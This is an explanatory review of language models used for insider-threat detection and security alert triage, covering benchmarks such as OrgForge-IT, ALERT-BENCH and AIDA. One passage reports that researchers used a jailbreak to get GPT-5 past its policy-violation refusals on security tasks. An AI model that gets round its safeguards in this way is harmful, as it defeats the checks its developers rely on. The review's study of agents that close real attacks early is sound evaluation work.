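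A third group, Song, Zhang and Gao, fine-tuned a language model first on general patterns of behaviour and then on data from individual users, to help it tell harmless oddities from threats. Flynt cites their F1 of 0.894 as the best known result on r6.2. It cannot be ranked against the scores in the table, which come from a different release. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, decline to compare it with their own r4.2 results for that reason, and because the two tests count different things. A score on r6.2 is also fragile because the release has only five insiders. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, corrected errors in the released calendars and counted 73 days of misuse in r6.2, 45 of them by one person.

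*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tests two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen, without fine-tuning. The test data includes no innocent employees. One model describes each run of ten events with 17 risk indicators, and another judges the sequence of descriptions. The best setup scored 11.4 percentage points higher in F1 on r5.2 than an earlier system, which had caught every threat but raised many false alarms.

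All the data, however, came from the 99 insiders' own logs. Alghamdi and colleagues took each insider's longest burst of malicious activity and some innocent activity on either side, so 46% of the test items were malicious. They acknowledge that precision and F1 reflect this selection. Their test measures how well a model can tell when a known insider is misbehaving, but not how often it would flag one of the other 1,901 employees.

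### Scores that depend on who the employee is

A model can also rate a day as suspicious partly because of who the employee is. Angdembay fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the daily records of simulated employees with no recorded misuse. The worse the model predicts the text of a new day, the higher that day's anomaly score. Each text starts with a profile of the employee, including their place in the organisation and simulated personality traits, and then lists the day's activity.

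The AUC for separating days of misuse in r4.2 from normal days was 0.66 when the score covered the whole text and 0.84 when it covered only the activity. In 99.5% of the pairs of days behind these figures, the two days belong to different employees. But an analyst reviewing one employee's alerts needs to know which days are unusual for that employee. Within each employee's own days, the average AUC was 0.68 for the whole text and 0.85 for the activity alone.

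The profile still affects the score even when it is not itself scored, because the model reads it. Angdembay replaced employees' profiles with those of other people and left the activity unchanged. The fine-tuned model then gave each piece of activity a probability about 14% lower on average, while the original Qwen model's probabilities barely changed. An employee whose recorded role is out of date could therefore look more suspicious without doing anything different.

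Angdembay also checked explanations based on features, or patterns inside the model, that are more active on days of misuse. For one of the five features selected on r4.2, a single person accounted for 83% of the activity among the insiders used to select it. Removing all five made the model worse at predicting employees' activity, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. This test therefore does not support telling an analyst that a flag rested on "insider features".

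### From one simulated company to another

Yu and colleagues built ChimeraLog to be more realistic than CERT. It simulates a month at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees. Language models play the employees, who plan their days, hold meetings, and write emails and code. Some carry out one of 15 attacks alongside their normal work. The experts rated ChimeraLog 4.20 for realism, compared with 1.78 for CERT.

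Yu and colleagues tested four conventional detectors, none of them a language model. Their abstract gives an average F1 of 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT, but the scores in their results table average lower, at 0.76 and 0.93. The gap between the two datasets is about the same in both sets of figures.

The detectors did far worse when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. After training on CERT, three of the four flagged every item in ChimeraLog, so their recall and false-positive rate were both 100%. The fourth, DS-IID, dropped from an F1 of 0.96 on CERT to about 0.47 on ChimeraLog. When the detectors were trained on ChimeraLog and tested on CERT, DS-IID held up fairly well, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.80, while the other three scored between 0.32 and 0.64.

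Language models that need no training on a company's logs might suffer less from such a move, but the RedChronos results cast some doubt on this. With the same prompt, the distilled Qwen model flagged 16% of innocent entries on r4.2 and 2% on r5.2, two releases of the same dataset. A buyer who had seen only the r5.2 result would have underestimated the false-alarm rate on r4.2 by a factor of eight.

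In ChimeraLog, the simulated employees' average working day ended at 10:47 p.m. when DeepSeek V3 played them, apparently because they got stuck in loops while polishing documents. With GPT-4o, it ended at 7:48 p.m. Late work is a common warning sign in insider detection, so a fault in the simulator can make innocent employees look guilty or make a real attack harder to spot.

### RedChronos at work

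Xiaohongshu also uses RedChronos in its security operations centre. Li and colleagues report from historical logs that the system cuts the number of log samples staff have to analyse by about 90%. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it cuts the workload by over 90%.

The figure measures how many logs reach a human. Closing nine out of ten logs at random would save as much reading, so the figure does not show whether the system closes the right ones. Li and colleagues do not report the live system's recall, the number of real cases among the logs it closed, or any measurement of working time.

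It is also unclear how much of the saving concerns insiders. The paper's company data are 10,000 alerts from September to November 2024, produced by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which monitors laptops and other devices. The logs that RedChronos handles include reports of outdated operating systems and suspicious software, which are often routine maintenance problems. Closing those correctly is useful but much easier than deciding whether Joan is stealing.

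For more serious threats, RedChronos can cut off an employee's access to the company network before passing the case to a human. A false escalation could therefore lock out an innocent person before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### OrgForge-IT: 51 days and three insiders

Flynt's OrgForge-IT, the simulated company in which Jax tricked Chris, is the most informative of these tests for triage because it follows employees from first flag to final verdict. An ordinary program determines everything that happens in the company, and language models only write the messages and emails. This prevents contradictions, such as a chat message putting an incident at 3 a.m. and a ticket putting it at 9 a.m.

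The test covers 51 simulated days and 2,904 records, of which 106 belong to insider activity. The other 96.4% are noise. There are three insiders:

- Jordan is negligent and leaves a secret credential, such as a password or an access key, in the description of a code change.
- Tasha is disgruntled. She writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours.
- Jax is malicious. He hoards files, emails data to a private address and deceives colleagues, while keeping his own messages deliberately bland.

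Flynt ran ten models through the same three stages. In the baseline stage, the model reads records from before any insider activity began and flags anyone who looks unusual, so every flag is false. In the triage stage, it reads the later records in seven-day windows and escalates employees who show at least two warning signs. A separate scan looks for exposed credentials. In the verdict stage, the model gets an escalated employee's full timeline and chat messages, and rates the person innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. A rating of suspicious or likely threat counts as an accusation.

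The main results leave Jordan out and score only Tasha and Jax. F1 in the table is calculated over people.

| Model | Innocent employees flagged at baseline | Triage F1 | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Devstral 2 | 2.1% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.3% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.3% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
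| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Every model caught both Tasha and Jax. A model with a verdict F1 of 0.80 also accused one innocent person, so its precision was two out of three.

DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B have the same verdict F1, but Llama escalated far more innocent employees at triage. At baseline, DeepSeek escalated three people, including 1 of the 48 innocent employees, while Llama escalated 41, including 39 of the 48. Llama then cleared 38 of those 39 at the verdict stage, which is why its final score looks respectable.

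With Llama, human investigators doing the last stage would have to investigate 41 people to find two insiders. Even if a model did that stage, the system would go through the private messages of 38 people who had nothing to do with the case.

Llama 3.3 70B also flagged too much in Li and colleagues' test, marking 64% of innocent entries in r4.2 as malicious. Since the data, prompts and researchers were all different, the over-flagging probably comes from the model itself. *HIDBench* (2026) found a similar divide between conservative and over-sensitive models on general intrusion logs.

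### The employee whose account was taken over

Chris was the one innocent person whom eight models still accused. On day 19, Jax phoned him, and seventeen minutes later somebody logged in to Chris's account. The system filed that login under Chris's name, so an analyst who read only Jax's records would not see it.

The login differed from Chris's usual ones in several ways.

| | Login after the call | Chris's normal pattern |
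|---|---|---|
| Device | an unfamiliar Mac | an iPhone or Android phone |
| Second login step | a one-time code | a push notification or text message |
| Network | a home internet address | the company network |
| Work around the same time | none | Zoom and Jira activity as usual |

No single difference is enough to clear Chris. He might have bought a Mac and used it at home, and if he were a thief, he might have done so to avoid the company network. The case for his innocence depends on combining the differences with the phone call and the other events of that day. Plenty of other evidence already pointed to the caller, no work followed the strange login, and Chris's own devices carried on as normal. Flynt argues that one person could not plausibly keep up two such different sessions at once. This slightly overstates the case, since people do own several devices, but the two sessions and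 the call together make a stolen login a much better explanation.

Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris by combining the device evidence with his usual login methods, and Devstral 2 cleared him by tracing the login back to Jax's call.

The other eight also connected the call to the login. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that all his other logins that day came from his known device on the company network, but still rated him suspicious. Mistral Large and GLM-5 rated him a likely threat and listed the caller's deception among his own behaviours.

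DeepSeek v3.2 described Chris as a victim of social engineering, the use of deception to get someone's access, but still rated him suspicious. The rating is partly understandable because Chris's account was dangerous, and a security team should have locked it at once, but the form had no rating for an innocent person with a compromised account. Opus and Devstral rated him correctly on the same form. Separate ratings for the account and the person would show how much of DeepSeek's error comes from the form.

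All ten models detected the attack, but the records made this easier by including much of the answer. One field in the login record shows that a phone call came before the login, and another gives the number of minutes between them. In a real company, an analyst might have to find the call in a separate system and think of comparing the times.

Flynt also tried a more conversational prompt on four of the models. Opus and Devstral still cleared Chris, while Sonnet and Haiku still accused him. Opus wrote that Chris was the victim of a phone attack, but the scoring program recorded the attack as missed because it accepted only exact labels from a fixed list. With the conversational prompt, Haiku flagged two of the 48 innocent employees at baseline instead of one.

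The ranking of the models depends almost entirely on Chris. If Opus had accused him, its verdict F1 would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.80, and DeepSeek would have tied for first place if it had cleared him. Flynt, working alone, tested one simulated company with two scored insiders. Opus and Devstral gave the same verdicts when run a second time on the same records, but this shows only that they are consistent about Chris, not how they would treat a different victim. The result for Llama 3.3 70B is better supported because it is based on 39 people.

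The ten models are also no longer the newest, and no one seems to have published a rerun with their successors. Later tests from 2026, by Alghamdi and colleagues and by Angdembay, used much smaller open-weight models, so they don't show how those successors would perform. Companies may well use such smaller models for this work, because they can run them without sending employees' logs to an outside provider. Li and colleagues focused on open models because of confidentiality.

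### Two warning signs in seven days

OrgForge-IT's escalation rule requires two warning signs within a week, which is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. Suppose each innocent employee in a company of 10,000 produces a warning sign at random, once every 20 weeks on average. In a given week, about 490 of them will produce at least one, but only about 12 will produce two or more. The reduction is smaller if a single event, such as Joan's midnight download, can count as two signs.

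Kausar and colleagues tested a similar rule in a simulation with eight insiders, using a detector that is not a language model. Requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a case reduced the number of innocent people confirmed as threats from 49.3 per run to 0.2. However, the system took longer to confirm the real cases, and a thief keeps their access until then.

The two-signal rule never catches someone like Jordan, because leaving a credential in a code change is a single event of a single kind, however serious the leak. Lowering the threshold to one for everybody would bring back the 490 weekly flags. Flynt's solution is the separate scan, which escalates an exposed credential immediately and leaves the two-signal rule in place for ambiguous behaviour. The main results do not include that scan, so they don't show how well the models handle careless employees.

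The seven-day window creates a different blind spot. Over three successive days, Jax copies files to a folder on his computer, compresses them into one archive, and moves the archive to a cloud service or a removable drive. Each step can look routine on its own. If each window runs from Monday to Sunday, a theft that starts on Saturday or Sunday is split between two windows.

This is an argument about the design, not a failure that Flynt measured. All ten models pieced the theft together, but Jax had given them many other reasons to escalate him, and they saw his full timeline at the verdict stage. The record of the last step also included the day the theft began, a field that real logs rarely have.

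Overlapping windows that move forward one day at a time would always capture a three-day theft in full, but they would not help with one that takes two months. A longer window would help, but it also gives innocent people more time to show two odd signals. In the company of 10,000, a single 13-week window would flag about 1,400 innocent employees, compared with about 160 for separate weekly windows over the same period.

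## How a model investigates an alert and why it closes real attacks

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose which records the model would read, but a triage agent in a company has to find them itself. It starts with one alert and decides what to search for and when to stop, so it can close a real attack because it searched in the wrong place. The best measurements of this come from simulated networks attacked by outsiders, so they apply to insiders only by analogy.

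### Read, search, decide

An investigating agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads the alert and a list of the searches it may run, then picks a search. An ordinary program runs that search in the SIEM and returns the matching records. The model reads them and either picks another search or escalates or closes the alert. A cap on the number of searches keeps the loop from running forever.

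*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes an example much like an insider alert. A simulated employee, Rebecca Blake, logged in to her mailbox from an internal address. The model retrieved records of seven successful logins over three minutes and classified them as a script using her account, with a stated confidence of 95%. A second instance of the same model generated the counterargument that none of the logins had failed or come from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third instance correctly closed the alert.

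The first instance had found the right records and read too much into them. If the loop had ended there, an investigator would have started looking into Blake over normal activity by her mail program.

### ALERT-BENCH: five ways to organise an investigation

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded logs from a simulated company through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack and the other 1,022 are benign. An agent can look up alerts by rule, machine and time, search for a user name or network address, count alerts, and look for unusual patterns, but it is never shown the right answer.

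They ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in five common designs:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five, and chooses each one in light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes itself checking questions, answers them and then revises.

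The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Design | Attacks missed, of 225 | False escalations, of 1,022 | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 92.6% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 89.5% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 90.0% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 85.6% |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 81.8% |
| Closing every alert | 225 (100%) | 0 | 82.0% |

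Direct-Prompt's recall of 0.596 means that it caught 134 attacks and missed 91. F1 equals 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false escalations + missed), so the published F1 of 0.744 is consistent with only one false escalation. Direct-Prompt therefore made 134 + 1,021 = 1,155 right decisions out of 1,247, or 93%. A buyer told only that percentage would not know that the agent had closed two in every five attack alerts. CoVe was slightly less accurate than a program that closes every alert unread.

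Extra computing did not help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per alert, and CoVe used 33,000. Most of the attacks were recognisable, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five designs. A company could run all five and escalate every alert that any of them flagged, but this would also produce 143 false escalations.

Outside ALERT-BENCH, the language-model filter that Canale tested also missed attacks this way, closing every alert on 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught.

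### Treating an empty search as proof of innocence

Tsegai and colleagues read the record of each investigation to find out where the designs went wrong. The clearest pattern was a link between empty searches and closed attack alerts. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches retrieved a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

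An empty search result is evidence against an attack only if the attack would have left a record where the agent searched. A scanner probing a website may request thousands of different web addresses, each only once. In a later test on a second simulated company, the agent searched for one such address, found only the alert it had started with, and closed the alert. Searching for the machine that sent the requests might well have uncovered the other requests.

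Across the five designs, GPT-4.1 closed 1,148 alerts after retrieving no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample. An alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, so by Bayes' rule the empty searches provided practically no evidence of innocence. Closing alerts after empty searches does little harm to the overall score only because most alerts are innocent, which made the other 937 closures correct.

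More searching can make the model more likely to close a real attack, because each search is another chance to find nothing and the model seems to treat every empty result as evidence for closing the alert. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

Still, this error explains only some of the missed attacks. If ReAct had missed attacks at its lower rate of 30.3% throughout, it would have missed about 68 instead of 116. That estimate is probably too low, because the alerts that produced empty searches may have been harder to begin with. Across all five designs, 391 of the 602 missed attacks came after the agent had retrieved something.

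Search agents outside security have a similar weakness. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on research questions after removing every document that supported the right answer. All the models did worse with this search than with no search, though a sensible researcher would have ignored the useless results. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents treat an empty result as data, and that an explicit error message stops them from inventing answers when a tool fails. But a search engine cannot send such a message when it has looked in the wrong place, because it cannot detect the mistake.

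### Reviews that break more than they repair

Making the model check its work, a natural response to missed attacks, made its decisions less accurate in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Both designs had about 90% of their decisions right before review, which partly explains these numbers. Changing 95 decisions at random would have repaired about 9 and broken 86, and Self-Refine did only a little better. CoVe also did a little better than random changes, which would have repaired about 15 of its decisions and broken 142. A review has to be very selective to be useful when most decisions are already right, and these reviews were hardly selective.

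On review, Self-Refine mostly switched from closing alerts to escalating them, and its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. CoVe switched about equally often in both directions, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and was rereading the same evidence, in the same context as the reasoning behind its first answer.

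An agent should also investigate more before closing an alert than before escalating it, since nobody may look at a closed alert again. The five designs searched about as much before either decision, running between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before closing as before escalating. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before each closure and 1.24 before each escalation, and three of the other designs also had fewer successful searches before closing. This is partly the empty-search problem again, because an agent that closes alerts after finding nothing will have fewer findings behind its closures. But it also points to a gap in the designs, none of which required a fuller investigation before closing.

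### AIDA: a thesis, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these failures. It gives three instances of the language model different roles and a shared log, where they can add entries but not change existing ones.

1. The Strategist chooses the searches, up to five per round. An ordinary program, the Executor, runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
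2. The Strategist commits to a thesis, "attack" or "no attack", and cites the records that support it.
3. The Adversary reads the alert, the thesis and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the records contradict the thesis, or that some specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the thesis and the objection against the records. It then decides, or sends the Strategist back for another round, with a maximum of three rounds.

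The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can close one only if it has a positive innocent explanation or the alert shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or odd behaviour. Its instructions state that a lack of supporting events in the searches is not enough by itself to close an alert.

With GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and made 12 false escalations. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. Almost all of the extra work was worthwhile, because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks and even a perfect system would have escalated those. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always retrieved at least one record before deciding on an attack alert.

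The fall from 91 missed attacks to 7, however, had already happened by the time the Strategist committed to a thesis, before the instances argued over it. The Judge recovered no attacks after that point and never requested a second round. It overturned the Strategist's thesis 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 were innocent alerts, like Rebecca Blake's, that the Strategist would have escalated. The later stages therefore cut false escalations from 43 to 12.

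Tsegai and colleagues ran an ablation on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. The results point to the same conclusion.

| Who takes part | Who decides | Attacks missed | False escalations | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist, Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist, Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
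| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed as many attacks as the Strategist alone and made four fewer false escalations, but it used more than five times as many tokens. With so few errors, most of these differences could be due to chance. The only statistically clear result is that AIDA does worse without the Judge, when the Adversary makes the final decision, which suggests that an instance assigned to find fault should not also decide.

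The improvement most likely comes from the Strategist's instructions, which describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and tell the model to try other searches when one returns nothing. They also note that the alert's text may be the only signal of scanning.

That last hint suits this test very well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules, both for faulty requests to a web server, and neither rule produced any innocent alerts in the sample. A fixed policy of escalating alerts from those two rules and closing everything else would have missed 5 attack alerts and made no false escalations, fewer of each than AIDA. Nobody could have relied on that policy in advance, and it would fail quickly at a company with a few broken links on its website. But an agent could do very well on this sample by learning that faulty web requests are suspicious, and Tsegai and colleagues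 adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

The second simulated company is better evidence that AIDA works more generally, because the instructions were unchanged and the attack was more varied, with password cracking and data theft as well as scanning. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts there and wrongly escalated 2 of the 317 harmless ones. This result is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and the recordings for both companies come from the same research project.

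### Why other tests report better scores

Language models look much more dependable on SIABench, the test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026). Each task gives the model an alert and a recording of network traffic, and the model examines the recording with standard tools before it calls the alert true or false.

| Model | First set: attacks recognised | First set: false alarms recognised | Second set: attacks recognised | Second set: false alarms recognised |
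|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5 was right on 98% of the first set and 97% of the second. These are good results, but the task was easier than ALERT-BENCH because Jajodia and colleagues cut the traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets and gave the model the piece that went with the alert. The model still had to know what to look for, but it could not search the wrong machine or the wrong week. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent has to choose which machine and which week to search.

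GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors on some of the security tasks, so Jajodia and colleagues got it to finish them with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety rules. A company that uses the model without a jailbreak might get refusals on such tasks.

Accuracy also depends on class balance, the mix of attacks and innocent alerts. In the second set, closing every alert would be right 86% of the time, as often as DeepSeek-Reasoner was. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time on that set but missed one attack out of five. If Direct-Prompt kept its ALERT-BENCH error rates, it would be right 80% of the time on a test that was half attacks. If 1 alert in 1,000 were an attack, it would be right 99.9% of the time and still miss 40% of the attacks.

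GPT-5 escalated none of the 80 innocent alerts, but its true false-escalation rate could still be as high as nearly 4%. If the alerts concerned employees, a rate that high would mean escalating many innocent people.

The score also depends on whether the model may decline to decide, an option that Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave their models in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Their workflow starts with a summary of the network alerts in a half-hour window. In the first call, the model picks up to four ready-made searches, may write one of its own, and must choose keywords to look for in the text logs. It summarises the results in a second call, and in a third it gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round.

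They ran each model 100 times on logs from an attack on a web server and 100 times on logs from a quiet period.

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: uncertain | Attack: benign | Quiet period: malicious | Quiet period: uncertain | Quiet period: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 85 |
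| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 52 |

GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time and called the quiet period uncertain every time. If analysts have to check every uncertain alert, the model saves them no work because it never closes anything, but if the company ignores those alerts, it catches every attack with no false escalations. Eilertsen and colleagues counted "uncertain" as wrong, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 50%, the lowest of the four models, while Claude 3 Haiku's was 92%.

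The searches helped. When the models got only the opening summary, none of them ever rated the attack malicious. GPT-5-mini rated everything uncertain, and Gemma rated everything benign.

However, the 100 runs are repetitions of a single case. The attack included 286 failed logins to one account, which is hard to miss once a model searches for the word "failure". Eilertsen and colleagues also invented the alert, whose full text was "Suspicious behaviour". The results show how consistently each model judges one easy attack and one quiet half hour, but they show very little about how many different attacks it would catch.

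Unlike the agents in ALERT-BENCH, an agent from Amazon Web Services erred towards escalating too much. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed past incidents in test cloud accounts, where the agent had to find the evidence itself. It missed only 14 of 475 attacks but escalated 85 of 319 innocent cases, or 27%, although the rates they give for each type of incident imply about 100. They do not name the model the agent used. Since 60% of the cases were attacks, 84% of the agent's escalations were right. With the same error rates, only about 4% of its escalations would be right if 1% of cases were attacks.

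The agent did worst on malicious files, where it escalated more than half of the innocent cases. It could read only the log of actions in the cloud account, which does not show what programs run inside a machine. When short of evidence, this agent often escalated, whereas GPT-4.1 tended to close the alert.

### How much depends on the model

GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and some of its missed attacks may be due to the model itself. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 178 Wazuh alerts from a simulated network without running any searches. GPT-4.1 missed 31 of 104 real threats, while the older GPT-4o missed only 6. But GPT-4o also flagged 52 of the 74 harmless alerts, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. Changing the model can therefore turn a system that closes too many alerts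 into one that escalates too many, even with the same prompt.

AIDA's results varied just as widely when Tsegai and colleagues ran it with other models. On the 300-alert subset, Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, missed as many attacks and made as many false escalations as GPT-4.1. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attacks but also made 31 false escalations, and Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 attacks.

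Newer models seem more persistent. In SIABench's longer investigations, GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.6% and GPT-5 on 0.4%. Those tasks ask for an answer to a specific question, so it is clear when the model has not finished. In alert triage, a model can close an alert at any point, with no sign in the task that it has stopped too soon.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with more recent models, on office tasks such as refunds and record updates. In 175 of its cases, the right response was to check certain facts and then do nothing. Claude Opus 5 stopped before completing the checks in 35 to 37% of these cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30 to 35%, depending on the software around the model. So after several generations, models still tend to stop early, at least outside security.

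Lin and colleagues also tested whether a written warning helps. They hid a decisive record from three other models and told them that missing evidence does not imply safety. The warning made no clear difference to how often the models went ahead anyway, though with 43 cases per model the test could have missed a modest effect. AIDA's instructions contain a similar warning, and it would be worth testing how much of AIDA's improvement depends on it.

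Nobody appears to have run the five basic designs in ALERT-BENCH on a newer model, so it is unknown whether they would still miss at least 40% of the attacks.

### Which failures should carry over to insider cases

The 40% figure should not be applied to insider threats, because it comes from one older model and one simulated attack. Nearly all of the attack alerts were for web scanning, which employees have little reason to do to their own company. The way the errors arise is a better guide to how a model would handle insider alerts.

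The empty-search error should carry over to insider cases and may well be worse there, because much of the relevant evidence is never recorded. If Joan uploads stolen designs to a service that nobody has connected to the monitoring software, a search for uploads finds nothing, and an agent that behaves like GPT-4.1 closes the alert.

With insiders, the error can also make an innocent person look guilty. If Joan copied the files at her manager's spoken request, a search for a ticket finds nothing, and an agent inclined to escalate could take that as a sign of guilt. How strongly a missing ticket suggests theft depends on how often genuine handovers leave one. If 30% of them do and thefts never do, finding no ticket multiplies the odds of theft by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. That is far too little to justify an investigation, but a model that has searched three times for an innocent explanation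 and found nothing may escalate anyway. No one has measured this version of the error.

AIDA's remedy would therefore cause some false escalations. It lets an agent close an alert on unusual behaviour only when there is positive evidence of an innocent explanation. This works well when the logs contain such evidence, as they did for Rebecca Blake. Joan's logs contain none, so AIDA would probably escalate her whether or not she was a thief. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the agent access to job roles, approved maintenance and change records, which would clear some people in her position but not Joan.

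Self-review should fail similarly here, since the problem was rereading the same evidence and had little to do with web scanning. This matters for products such as DTEX's, in which a Reviewer checks an Analyst's conclusion. A buyer could ask whether the Reviewer is given the Analyst's reasoning or only the evidence, and how many right decisions it overturns for each wrong one it overturns. The lack of extra effort before closing an alert also comes from the design and should affect any kind of alert. It is easier to fix, because a company can set a minimum number of successful searches and audit a sample of the alerts the agent closes.

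Better investigation will not help when malicious and innocent activity leave the same records. Three attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH had log lines identical to innocent ones except for the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. Such alerts were rare in that benchmark because a web scanner makes requests that ordinary users seldom make, but they should be much more common in insider cases.

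## What is lost when a model filters the alert queue

When a triage model wrongly closes an attack alert, an analyst may still see the attack, because the model may have passed on another alert for it. ALERT-BENCH counted mistakes alert by alert. Canale used language models to filter the alerts of the simulated 200-person company, and also counted how many attacks disappeared from the queue entirely. The models cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3, but they also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had caught.

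### Two days of alerts

Three of the company's 26 attack types are explicitly insider abuse of privileged access: an engineer uses emergency access when there is no emergency, an approval for a sensitive change comes seconds after the request, or somebody raises a computing quota without approval. The loss figures combine all 26 types, and many alerts name a device or a service instead of a person, so the figures are only partly about insiders.

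Canale simulated two days that included a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday as innocent surprises. In the day and a half after a warm-up period, 73 attacks took place. Rarity-weighted fusion, which combines weak signals and discounts rules that fire often, raised 114 alerts. Of these, 65 concerned 39 of the attacks and 49 were false. Fusion missed the other 34 attacks before any language model was involved.

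The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some context. For a person, this included their role, team and usual hours, and whether they were on call. The model labelled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", gave a confidence score, and listed the events it relied on. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

The two models were Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Canale calls Gemini 4 and ran at its low reasoning setting. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks. In Google's comparison of the Gemini 4 family, reproduced by Willison (2026), Hydrogen scores 54 on a general quality index, Carbon 60 and Neon 61. Carbon and Neon might lose fewer attacks, but Canale did not test them.

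### Closed alerts and lost cases

Each attack alert that the model closes counts as one mistake. A case is lost when the model closes every alert for an attack that the detectors caught. The alert counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reaching analysts | 114 | 33 | 43 |
| False alarms among them | 49 | 4 | 5 |
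| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Attack alerts closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks lost | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Recall, over all 73 attacks | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

(The model could recognise an attack in only 59 of the 65 true alerts, because the events it saw for the other six did not include any of the attack's own.)

Flash-lite closed 53% of the attack alerts but lost 44% of the attacks, because some attacks had a second alert that it did not close. A model loses an attack only if it closes every alert on it. If it closes each alert independently with probability c, the chance of losing an attack that has m alerts is c^m. At flash-lite's rate, that is 53% for an attack with one alert, 28% for two and 15% for three. Mistakes about the same attack are probably not independent, because its alerts share evidence, so extra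 alerts likely reduce the chance of losing an attack by less than these figures suggest.

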